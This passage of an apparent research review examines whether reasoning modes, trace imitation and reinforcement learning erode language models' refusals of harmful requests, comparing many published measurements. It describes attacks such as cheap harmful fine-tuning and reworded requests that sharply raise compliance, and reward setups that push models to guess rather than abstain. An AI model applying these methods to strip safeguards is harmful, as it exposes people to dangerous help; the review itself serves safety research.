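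The same problem affects the either-part rate, which rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a highly significant increase at every size. This rate counts unsafe text in either the trace or the answer, but with thinking off there is only an answer to count. Someone who can read the trace does encounter unsafe text more often with thinking on, but the increase doesn't show that thinking made the model more willing to help. The answer-level rate is the fairer test and shows a smaller effect.

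Two other studies found that thinking made Qwen3 less safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many jailbreaks, and classified the answers with Llama Guard 3. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4 to 41.4 percent for the 8B model, from 32.3 to 35.6 percent for the 14B model and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent for the 32B model. With 2,000 queries, the 8B increase is too large to be chance, so the audit's 8B result may have been weak because its requests were plainer.

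*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) also tested Qwen3-8B, using adversarial questions from the AttaQ dataset. The model's safety score on questions about deception fell from 0.90 with thinking off to 0.71 with thinking on. A reward model assigned these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the drop of 0.19 does not mean that the share of unsafe responses rose by 19 percentage points.

The same paper reports a much larger gap on deception between the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.35 and 0.91. But that distillation started from a base model, not the Instruct model, so the 0.19 gap between reasoning on and off is a much better guide to the effect of reasoning.

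*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with thinking on and off, using 1,128 harmful queries balanced across three levels of severity. GPT-4o rated how risky and how workable the answers were. Thinking made Qwen3 riskier at its smallest size, 0.6B, and at its largest, 235B, but safer at sizes in between. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found harm at some of these middle sizes, so the direction of the effect is not settled for mid-sized models. The two studies used different prompts and scoring scales, and thinking could make a model give harmful help more often but less of it each time.

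### How clean the switch is

The on-off comparison keeps the weights fixed, but the model still does some reasoning with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The model averaged 11,394 tokens and got 63 percent right with thinking on, and averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24 percent right with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) concludes that the non-thinking mode of such models is a softened form of thinking.

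If models also do some reasoning in non-thinking mode on harmful requests, the on-off tests would probably understate the effect of reasoning. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a model has much less need to reason about a request it can refuse in one sentence than about a competition problem.

A second complication is that developers usually create the switch by fine-tuning the model on examples of both modes, each marked with a control word. If the non-thinking examples contained more refusals, or firmer ones, the model would be safer with thinking off even if writing a trace did no harm. The comparison therefore shows how the two modes of a released model differ, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the training examples.

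### Suppressing and extending the trace

Researchers can also intervene directly on the trace in models without a reasoning switch. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three ways with the six R1 distillations. ZeroThink inserts an empty trace, so the model goes straight to its answer. LessThink inserts a short, finished trace saying that the model can answer without much thought. MoreThink stops the model from closing its trace, often by adding a word such as "Wait", until it has been stopped ten times or has written 10,000 tokens.

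The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to the 310 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, as judged by Llama Guard. The percentages are converted from the safety rates that Jiang and colleagues report. Llama Guard had agreed with human labels on 88.2 percent of 272 test responses, more than any of the three alternatives.

| R1 distillation | Normal | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
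| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 80.8 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.6 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama 8B | 53.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 57.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 70B | 44.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.1 |

These effects are far larger than those of Qwen3's switch. On 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, ZeroThink also lowered the unsafe rate, from 33–51 percent to 1–11 percent.

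Some of ZeroThink's improvement comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged responses with their traces included, and a response with an empty trace can only be unsafe in its answer. They also labeled traces and answers separately, for a set of models that includes the full R1. On StrongReject, 58.9 percent of normal responses were unsafe in the trace, the answer or both, but only 36.5 percent had an unsafe answer, so ignoring the traces would have lowered the rate by about 22 percentage points. ZeroThink brought the rate below 5 percent for every model, so it must also have made the answers much safer.

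Five of the six models started without refusal training, so it is surprising that emptying their reasoning traces made nearly all of their responses safe. They evidently had some safe behavior that their normal reasoning overrode. One possible source is the chat data that DeepSeek reused from V3 in the distillation examples, which may have included refusals with little or no reasoning.

The experiment doesn't show how selective this behavior is. All the prompts were harmful, so a model that became cautious about everything would have scored just as well. Llama Guard would also label an evasive or useless answer as safe.

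LessThink shows that a sentence or two in the trace can change the outcome, at least on plain requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) offers a possible reason: models often decide early in the trace whether to refuse.

MoreThink forces the models to reason for longer, and it also made them safer. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning makes these models unsafe, since harm did not simply increase with the amount of reasoning. The gain was small for the 7B model but large for the 70B model, whose unsafe rate fell from 44.7 to 13.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gives a model time to reconsider. The scoring may also explain part of the gain. A lengthened trace still contains any harmful material the model wrote before the extension, so the judge may be giving more weight to a refusal at the end than to what came before it.

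### OLMo 3 stage by stage

Latif and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning training by testing twelve 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training. They compared training stages because changing how a finished model reasons can't show what reasoning training did to it. Both main branches of OLMo 3 go through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of answers that Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

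| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After DPO | 5.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

Think had a higher unsafe rate than Instruct at every stage on both benchmarks. For the final models, the gap was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. But both branches ended with far lower unsafe rates than the base model, so Think gained less ability to refuse than Instruct did, rather than losing an ability the base model had.

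Reinforcement learning did not create the gap between the Think and Instruct branches, because the gap already existed after SFT and was smaller at the end. After SFT, the Instruct branch worsened more than the Think branch. Its rate on AILuminate doubled from 4.8 to 9.8 percent, while Think's rose from 13.8 to 15.3 percent. Later training can evidently weaken refusals even without reasoning traces. Differences of a percentage point or less mean little, because two runs of the same Instruct model gave 3.0 and 3.9 percent on SORRY-Bench.

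Reasoning may not explain the whole gap. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the branches' training differed in much more than whether the model writes a trace. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples in Think's SFT data, or 4 percent, came from safety datasets, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote their traces and answers. Think therefore learned how to handle harmful requests from a model that often helps with them, which alone might have made it less safe.

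The later training stages also had different aims. Think's preference pairs contrasted responses from a strong Qwen3 model with those from a very weak one, to improve its reasoning. Instruct's data also encouraged short answers, which may leave less room for harmful detail. Think's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, following instructions and general chat, with no separate safety category, yet its unsafe rate fell during that stage. The audit also set different output limits, 12,000 tokens for Think and 1,024 for Instruct.

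To isolate the effect of reasoning, one would train two copies of the base model on the same requests and final answers, and include reasoning traces in the training data for only one copy. OLMo's developers had no reason to do this because they were trying to build two useful products.

Ettinger and colleagues report that in their own tests, Think's safety score rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. They removed the traces before scoring, so the score also measures only the answers. In contrast, the audit found that DPO made Think less safe on both benchmarks, which suggests that the direction of a change this small depends on the test.

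### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The developers trained the other five OLMo versions, called RL-Zero, without SFT or DPO. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and used a different mix of tasks for each version.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
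| Mix | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Math | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| General | 55.7 | 59.3 |

Three of the five versions trained to reason through reinforcement learning were safer than the base model on both benchmarks, which suggests that this training does not always make a model less safe. The math version was safer on one benchmark and less safe on the other, and only the general version was clearly worse on both. Some of these differences may come from the prompt format, because the base model received its prompts as plain text to continue, while the others received them in a chat format.

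Even the result for the general version depends on the judge. In a supplementary check, Latif and colleagues had three models judge some of the OLMo versions under a different procedure. Haiku labeled 67 percent of the general version's responses unsafe, compared with 50 percent of the base model's. The other two judges rated the general version slightly safer than the base model. A GPT model labeled 31 percent of the general version's responses unsafe and 33 percent of the base model's, and Claude Opus labeled 21 and 28 percent. When the judges disagreed, Haiku was often the only one to label a response unsafe, typically for a borderline explanation or a long discussion of a harmful topic. Opus sometimes declined to score sensitive material, such as chemical and biological weapons, and its figures exclude those responses.

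### The claim that unsafe rates rise "in all cases"

According to the audit's abstract, more reasoning raises the unsafe rate "in all cases" across several model families. This accurately describes two sets of measurements, the four Qwen3 sizes and the matched stages of OLMo 3, where the version with more reasoning had the higher unsafe rate in every comparison.

The body of the paper is more careful. It notes that the Qwen3-8B increase is not significant, and neither is the OLMo gap on SORRY-Bench (p = 0.0090) after correcting for six comparisons. It says the audit as a whole does not establish a universal causal effect, and it finds no strict ordering of model types. VibeThinker-3B had lower answer-level rates than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size, on both AILuminate (18.3 vs. 21.8 percent) and SORRY-Bench (14.5 vs. 19.3 percent).

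Other evidence contradicts the abstract more directly. Gao and colleagues found that some Qwen3 models became safer with thinking on, and Jiang and colleagues found that the R1 distillations became safer when made to think for longer. The on-off tests still support the narrower claim that turning thinking on usually makes Qwen3 somewhat more likely to give a harmful answer.

### Commercial models and reworded requests

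The audit also compared three commercial models with six small open ones. When scored by its main judge, every commercial model had a lower unsafe rate than any of the open models.

| Models | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Three small open chat models | 10.8–21.8 | 5.7–19.3 |
| Two 1.5B open reasoning models | 54.5–55.2 | 53.6–58.2 |

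The two Claude models had low unsafe rates when Latif and colleagues ran them with thinking available, so a model can reason and still have a low unsafe rate. The table has no results for the two 1.5B reasoning models, one of them an R1 distillation, from before their reasoning training, so it isn't evidence that this training made them less safe.

The commercial models' figures partly reflect filtering by the providers. For GPT-5.5, 17.6 percent of the AILuminate prompts and 20.7 percent of the SORRY-Bench prompts were blocked or got an empty reply, and the audit counted all of these as safe. Excluding them raises the model's unsafe rates slightly, to 3.0 and 4.3 percent. The choice of judge affects the results more. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, the three commercial models fulfilled between 17.0 and 23.2 percent of requests, compared with 13.1 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Haiku also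 comes from the same company as two of the three commercial models.

Finally, Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 ways and scored the responses with that benchmark's judge. Under the rewording that worked best on each model, the rate of compliance rose from 13.1 to 91.5 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 23.2 to 58.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17.0 to 26.1 percent for GPT-5.5. Averages over all 20 rewordings can hide this weakness. Opus 4.8's average was 21.0 percent, slightly below its rate on the original requests, partly because some rewordings are so hard to process that a model may fail at the task without refusing it.

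Rewording the requests raised Qwen3's fulfillment rate much more than thinking did. On the original requests, thinking raised the rate by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on model size. Under the most effective rewording, Qwen3 already fulfilled 92.6 to 95.3 percent of requests with thinking off, which left little room for an increase. With thinking on, it fulfilled 97.9 to 99.1 percent.

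## Whether reinforcement learning or imitation erodes refusals

In the OLMo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested, the safety gap between Think and Instruct appeared before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that imitating reasoning traces erodes refusals more than RLVR does. Testing this requires experiments that apply one kind of training at a time to models that refuse reliably before that training.

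### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The concern is older than reasoning models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested both models before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful instructions, an early version of a benchmark now called HEx-PHI. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

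In an attack that cost less than $0.20, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Models also became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content, such as the Alpaca dataset, though the effect was smaller. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite old behavior (catastrophic forgetting), or that a dataset in which the model always helps may pull it toward helping.

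In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on only 100 harmless examples. The models' unsafe rates on HEx-PHI rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. Their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 percent, so the models had not broken down in general.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of refusals on a few unusual training examples that push the weights in directions that conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues compared high-conflict, low-conflict and randomly selected examples, and all three did similar damage. Filtering out the conflicting examples would therefore not have protected these models.

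The fine-tuned models retained some of what they had learned about refusing. Guo and colleagues converted the activity in each layer into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals. The models had learned to refuse before fine-tuning, so the result is evidence that fine-tuning can override learned refusals without erasing them.

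Fine-tuning on mathematics data can also erode refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful data. GSM8K's worked solutions are short, so a model can lose refusals without learning to write long reasoning traces.

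### What imitating long traces adds

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) comes close to the experiment that OLMo 3 could not provide. It trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base on the same mathematics problems and final solutions, either with or without long reasoning traces. Training with the traces substantially raised the unsafe rate of all three models on HEx-PHI, while training without them raised it much less.

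Since the problems and solutions matched, the traces must account for most of the damage. However, all three models were base models. They often gave short refusals before the training, as base models tend to, but these untrained refusals may be easier to remove than those of a finished chat model.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* started from chat models instead. Fine-tuning on 10,000 distilled reasoning examples raised the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI from 10.0 to 20.3 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent for the 7B version. These regressions are much smaller than the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw after 100 examples, possibly because Qwen's developers gave these models more thorough safety training than the models in that study received.

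The effect also did not appear in every run. Two runs with the 14B Qwen model, and runs with Google's Gemma 3 4B and Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, did not meet the study's criterion, which requires safety to fall while reasoning scores hold steady or improve. Ministral's reasoning got worse, which was enough to miss the criterion, but its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI did not rise either. Gemma's safety results were mixed.

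The study offers an explanation for the two models that regressed. It compared the direction in a model's internal activity that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with the direction that separates refusing from complying. In the middle and later layers, the two directions were slightly opposed, with an average similarity of about −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training that moved a model toward better reasoning would then also move it slightly away from refusal. But the training hardly improved the models' reasoning, and the 3B model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.7 to 28.6 percent. It is therefore unclear whether better reasoning displaced the refusals.

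### Why reinforcement learning might spare refusals

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without this cost. Their theory begins with the quantity that RLVR with a KL penalty tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that change. A large β keeps the model close to the starting model, and a small β lets it change more to increase its reward.

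Cho and colleagues group the possible responses to a prompt into paths, which are general patterns of response. Each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. If the starting model takes path r with probability p(r), the best possible trained model takes it with probability

p*(r) = p(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the paths that the model already takes, and it cannot create a path whose starting probability was zero.

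The change in safety follows in a few steps. Write w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) for the weight on a path. Z is then the average of w under the starting model, E[w], and the trained model's safety rate is E[s × w] / E[w]. By the definition of covariance, E[s × w] = E[s] × E[w] + Cov(s, w). Dividing by E[w] and subtracting the original safety rate E[s] leaves

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Cho and colleagues' proof shows that this is the exact change, although they present it as an upper limit on the size of the change. If safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. If unsafe paths are more likely to earn it, safety falls.

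Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90 percent of the time and complies the other 10 percent. Refusing is safe (s = 1) and complying is unsafe (s = 0). If both responses earn the same reward, they get the same weight, and the model still complies 10 percent of the time.

Now suppose complying earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0 and β = 1. The weights are e, or about 2.72, for complying and 1 for refusing. The average weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.72 = 1.17, so the probability of complying rises from 10 percent to 0.272 / 1.17, or about 23 percent. The formula gives the same answer, since the covariance is −0.155 and dividing it by 1.17 gives a fall in safety of about 13 percentage points.

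With β = 0.1, the weight on complying becomes exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model complies 99.96 percent of the time. The effect depends on the difference in reward divided by β, so a tiny difference has the same effect when β is small enough.

| Extra reward for complying | β | Complies before | Complies after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 99.96% |
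| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10% | 99.96% |

### What the theory leaves out

The biggest problem in applying this result to reasoning models is that their training prompts are mathematics and coding problems. The objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, so a harmful request that never appears in training contributes to neither. The objective therefore neither encourages nor prevents a change in the model's response to that request.

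A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes it better at algebra may also change how it answers a question about poisons. The theory doesn't account for this, because it finds the best distribution of responses for each prompt separately, as if training could change one without affecting the others. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside its intended tasks, which would make safety and reward independent. That would protect refusals if developers included harmful requests in training, gave every response to them the same reward and kept the KL penalty on, but RLVR on mathematics alone does none of these things.

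The KL penalty was also very weak in practice. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion for the models they trained themselves. At the larger value, a gain of 0.01 in average reward offsets ten units of divergence, the same ratio as in the last row of the table. If complying consistently earned any more reward than refusing, a penalty this small could not preserve refusals at the optimum. Real training stops well before the optimum, and the recipe they followed deliberately stops early, so early stopping may limit drift more than the penalty does.

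They also derive a worst-case limit for prompts on which safety and reward are not independent. The change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. In the worked example with β = 1, this limit is 44 points, compared with an actual fall of 13. With β = 0.1 it is about 300 points, which is uninformative because a safety rate cannot fall by more than 100. The theory is therefore reassuring mainly when the reward is independent of safety.

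### The experiment behind the theory

Cho and colleagues also compared eight fine-tuned models with their starting models. Six were trained with RLVR, and the other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained with SFT on reasoning data. They gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, including 1,000 from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful questions. They labeled the responses with a classifier from the makers of HarmBench.

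On average, the harmfulness rate fell by about 3 percentage points after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety, but the results for individual models are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of responses labeled harmful. The columns for all prompts combine the published results for the five datasets, weighted by dataset size.

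| Starting model | Training | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 59.8 | 39.4 | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, GRPO | 59.8 | 51.0 | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, GRPO | 26.0 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
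| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that gave harmful responses to 60 percent of the prompts and so had few refusals to lose. In the other four RLVR runs, the harmfulness rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. Pooling all six runs hid this increase, and the published significance test also used the pooled data and tested only for a rise in average harmfulness.

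Only the three runs that started from chat models bear on lost refusals. Their rates rose by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. The smallest increase could easily be due to chance, but the 32B model's increase on BeaverTails, from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, is about four standard errors. The same model hardly changed on the other 418 prompts. A second measure, a harm score from 0 to 4, also rose on BeaverTails for both chat models trained on mathematics, but it fell for the one trained on code. These results suggest a small loss of safety in some chat models after RLVR.

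SFT weakened the safety of the same 32B chat model much more than RLVR did. On BeaverTails, the two SFT models gave harmful responses 27.5 and 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for the RLVR model. All three runs started from the same model, so differences in earlier safety training cannot explain the gap.

The amount of learning may explain part of the difference, however. The RLVR run left the 32B model close to the chat model it started as, with little gain in mathematics. Its score rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3 to 16.7 percent on AIME 2024, which is one more problem out of 30. The SFT models became much stronger at reasoning, reaching 91.6 and 93.2 percent on MATH500 and 53.3 and 60.0 percent on AIME. A fair test of the two methods would compare the models' harmfulness after similar gains in reasoning.

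The prompt format is another limitation. Cho and colleagues tested every model with a bare template that ended in an instruction to think step by step. They found that a different template changed the harmfulness scores. The chat models might have refused more often in the format their developers intended, both before and after training.

### Comparing the methods at similar gains

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) provide a better-matched comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, although safety was only part of what they measured. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, including two safety datasets, WildJailbreak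 and WildGuardTest.

For SFT, the models imitated correct responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, they were trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The table shows the two larger models' gain on the trained task and average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Chat model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
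| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused almost no loss on other tasks, even where it taught the model more than SFT did. This answers the main objection to the comparison by Cho and colleagues, at least for forgetting in general. The result is weaker evidence about refusals, because Chen and colleagues report only the average over the five other tasks for each trained task. A 10-point fall on one safety dataset would lower that average by 2 points, and a small gain on another task could hide it.

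The SFT runs may also have been unusually destructive. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell from 41.6 to 0.0 percent, so the model had lost its general conversational ability as well as its refusals. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but SFT then did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less, and found that it was not the KL penalty. GRPO gave similar results with β = 0.05 and with no penalty in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. This is consistent with the results of Cho and colleagues, whose chat models kept most of their refusals with almost no penalty, but it fits their theory less well, because the theory relies on the penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

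How much the model forgot depended on who wrote the training responses, and when. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from responses it has just written. SFT on another model's responses pushes it toward text it might hardly ever have produced. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping SFT and changing the data. The model still forgot a great deal when it imitated correct responses it had written before training began, but it forgot little or nothing when it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data. In distillation from R1, by contrast, a much stronger model writes all of the traces.

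Training a model on its own responses might protect its refusals in another way. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that GRPO can reinforce only what a model already produces fairly consistently, so if a model nearly always refuses, there is little compliance to reward. That study used rewards from simulated user feedback instead of checkable answers, and earlier safety training helped or hurt depending on the task's design.

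*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) instead attributes forgetting to how far a model moves from its starting behavior on the new task, measured by KL divergence. On a toy task with images of digits, forgetting depended on this distance in the same way for SFT and reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, divergence and forgetting were only moderately correlated, at 0.52. For example, the small Llama model trained on MMLU diverged more when it imitated the 70B model than when it imitated itself, but forgot less.

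If the erosion of refusals depends even roughly on how far training moves a model from its starting point, short training runs are a poor guide to long ones. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for thousands of steps, with a KL penalty that did not limit its total drift.

### When reinforcement learning did erode refusals

The clearest evidence that RLVR can weaken refusals comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They split an early version of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, into branches. One branch was trained on a further 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, and another on the same amount of safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts). Both then went through the same SFT, which included refusal training, after which they refused nearly 90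 percent of harmful requests.

Lu and colleagues then used GRPO with a KL penalty to train both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59 percent in both branches. They then measured refusals on three sets of harmful requests and repeated the experiment with the Countdown task, running each version three times. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell.

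| Training task | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest common divisor | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |

This training had the features that Cho and colleagues rely on, a checkable reward unrelated to safety and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but refusals still declined. The training contained no harmful requests, so the decline must have come through the weights used for both mathematics and refusal, the route their theory leaves out.

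The two branches looked almost the same before RLVR but differed afterward, which also shows that a model's refusal rate before RLVR doesn't predict how many refusals it will keep. Studies of RLVR probably disagree partly because their starting models had different histories, and some had sturdier refusals than others.

The size of these losses may not hold for larger models. The models tested had 1 billion parameters and very little pretraining, about 49 billion tokens, and they scored no better than guessing on MMLU. When Lu and colleagues used a version pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, it still refused between 71 and 99.7 percent of the requests in each set after preference training (DPO), and the safety text no longer made a difference. They did not run GRPO on that version.

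The measure was also narrow. Lu and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. This method measured refusals well, since a separate classifier agreed with it on 97 to 99 percent of responses. But a response that doesn't refuse may still be useless to someone who wants to do harm, particularly when it comes from such a weak model. After DPO, the branches had clearly different refusal rates, but a test of harmful content found at most a weak difference between them.

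DPO on general preference data lowered the web-text branch's refusal rate by 32.2 points, nearly twice the drop from either arithmetic task. The two kinds of training differed in length and data, so the drops are not directly comparable. The results still show that reasoning training is only one of several ordinary procedures that can erode refusals when they don't reward refusing. Developers can add such a reward, and Jia and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with one improved both safety and reasoning.

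Across these experiments, imitating another model's traces usually erodes a chat model's refusals more than RLVR does. The effect of RLVR ranges from almost nothing in well-trained chat models to a substantial loss of refusals in small, lightly trained ones. None of these experiments both ran RLVR on a strong chat model for as long as a leading developer would and reported refusals separately, so the effect of a full-scale run is still unknown.

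### Refusing is different from admitting ignorance

Some of the literature on RLVR uses "refusal" to mean abstention, in which a model declines a factual question because it does not know the answer. The evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces refusals of harmful requests.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR makes models overconfident, worse at following instructions, and more vulnerable to jailbreaks and leaks of private data. They call these side effects a tax. To measure overconfidence, they counted how many questions in a factual quiz each model left unanswered. They also recorded accuracy on the questions that every model of the same size had attempted.

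| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The reasoning models attempted nearly every question. At the two Qwen sizes they were no more accurate than the chat models, so they mostly gave wrong answers to the questions the chat models had skipped. R1 was more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted, but only modestly accurate on those V3 skipped. The R1 models did not start from the chat models listed above them, so these are not before-and-after comparisons.

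The reward could explain why the RLVR models guess instead of saying "I don't know". A program that checks answers gives 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, but 1 for a lucky guess, so guessing can only raise the reward. The theory of Cho and colleagues applies directly here, provided that training includes questions the model can't answer. With β = 0.001, a 1 percent chance of guessing correctly would be enough to make the optimal model guess almost every time. Training doesn't include harmful requests, so the reward puts no such direct pressure on refusals.

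SFT and reinforcement learning also had similar results on this measure, leaving 102 and 103 questions unanswered at 14 billion parameters. But SFT weakened refusals of harmful requests far more than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that abstention and safety refusal have at least partly separate causes, so a fall in abstention should not count as evidence of lost safety refusals.

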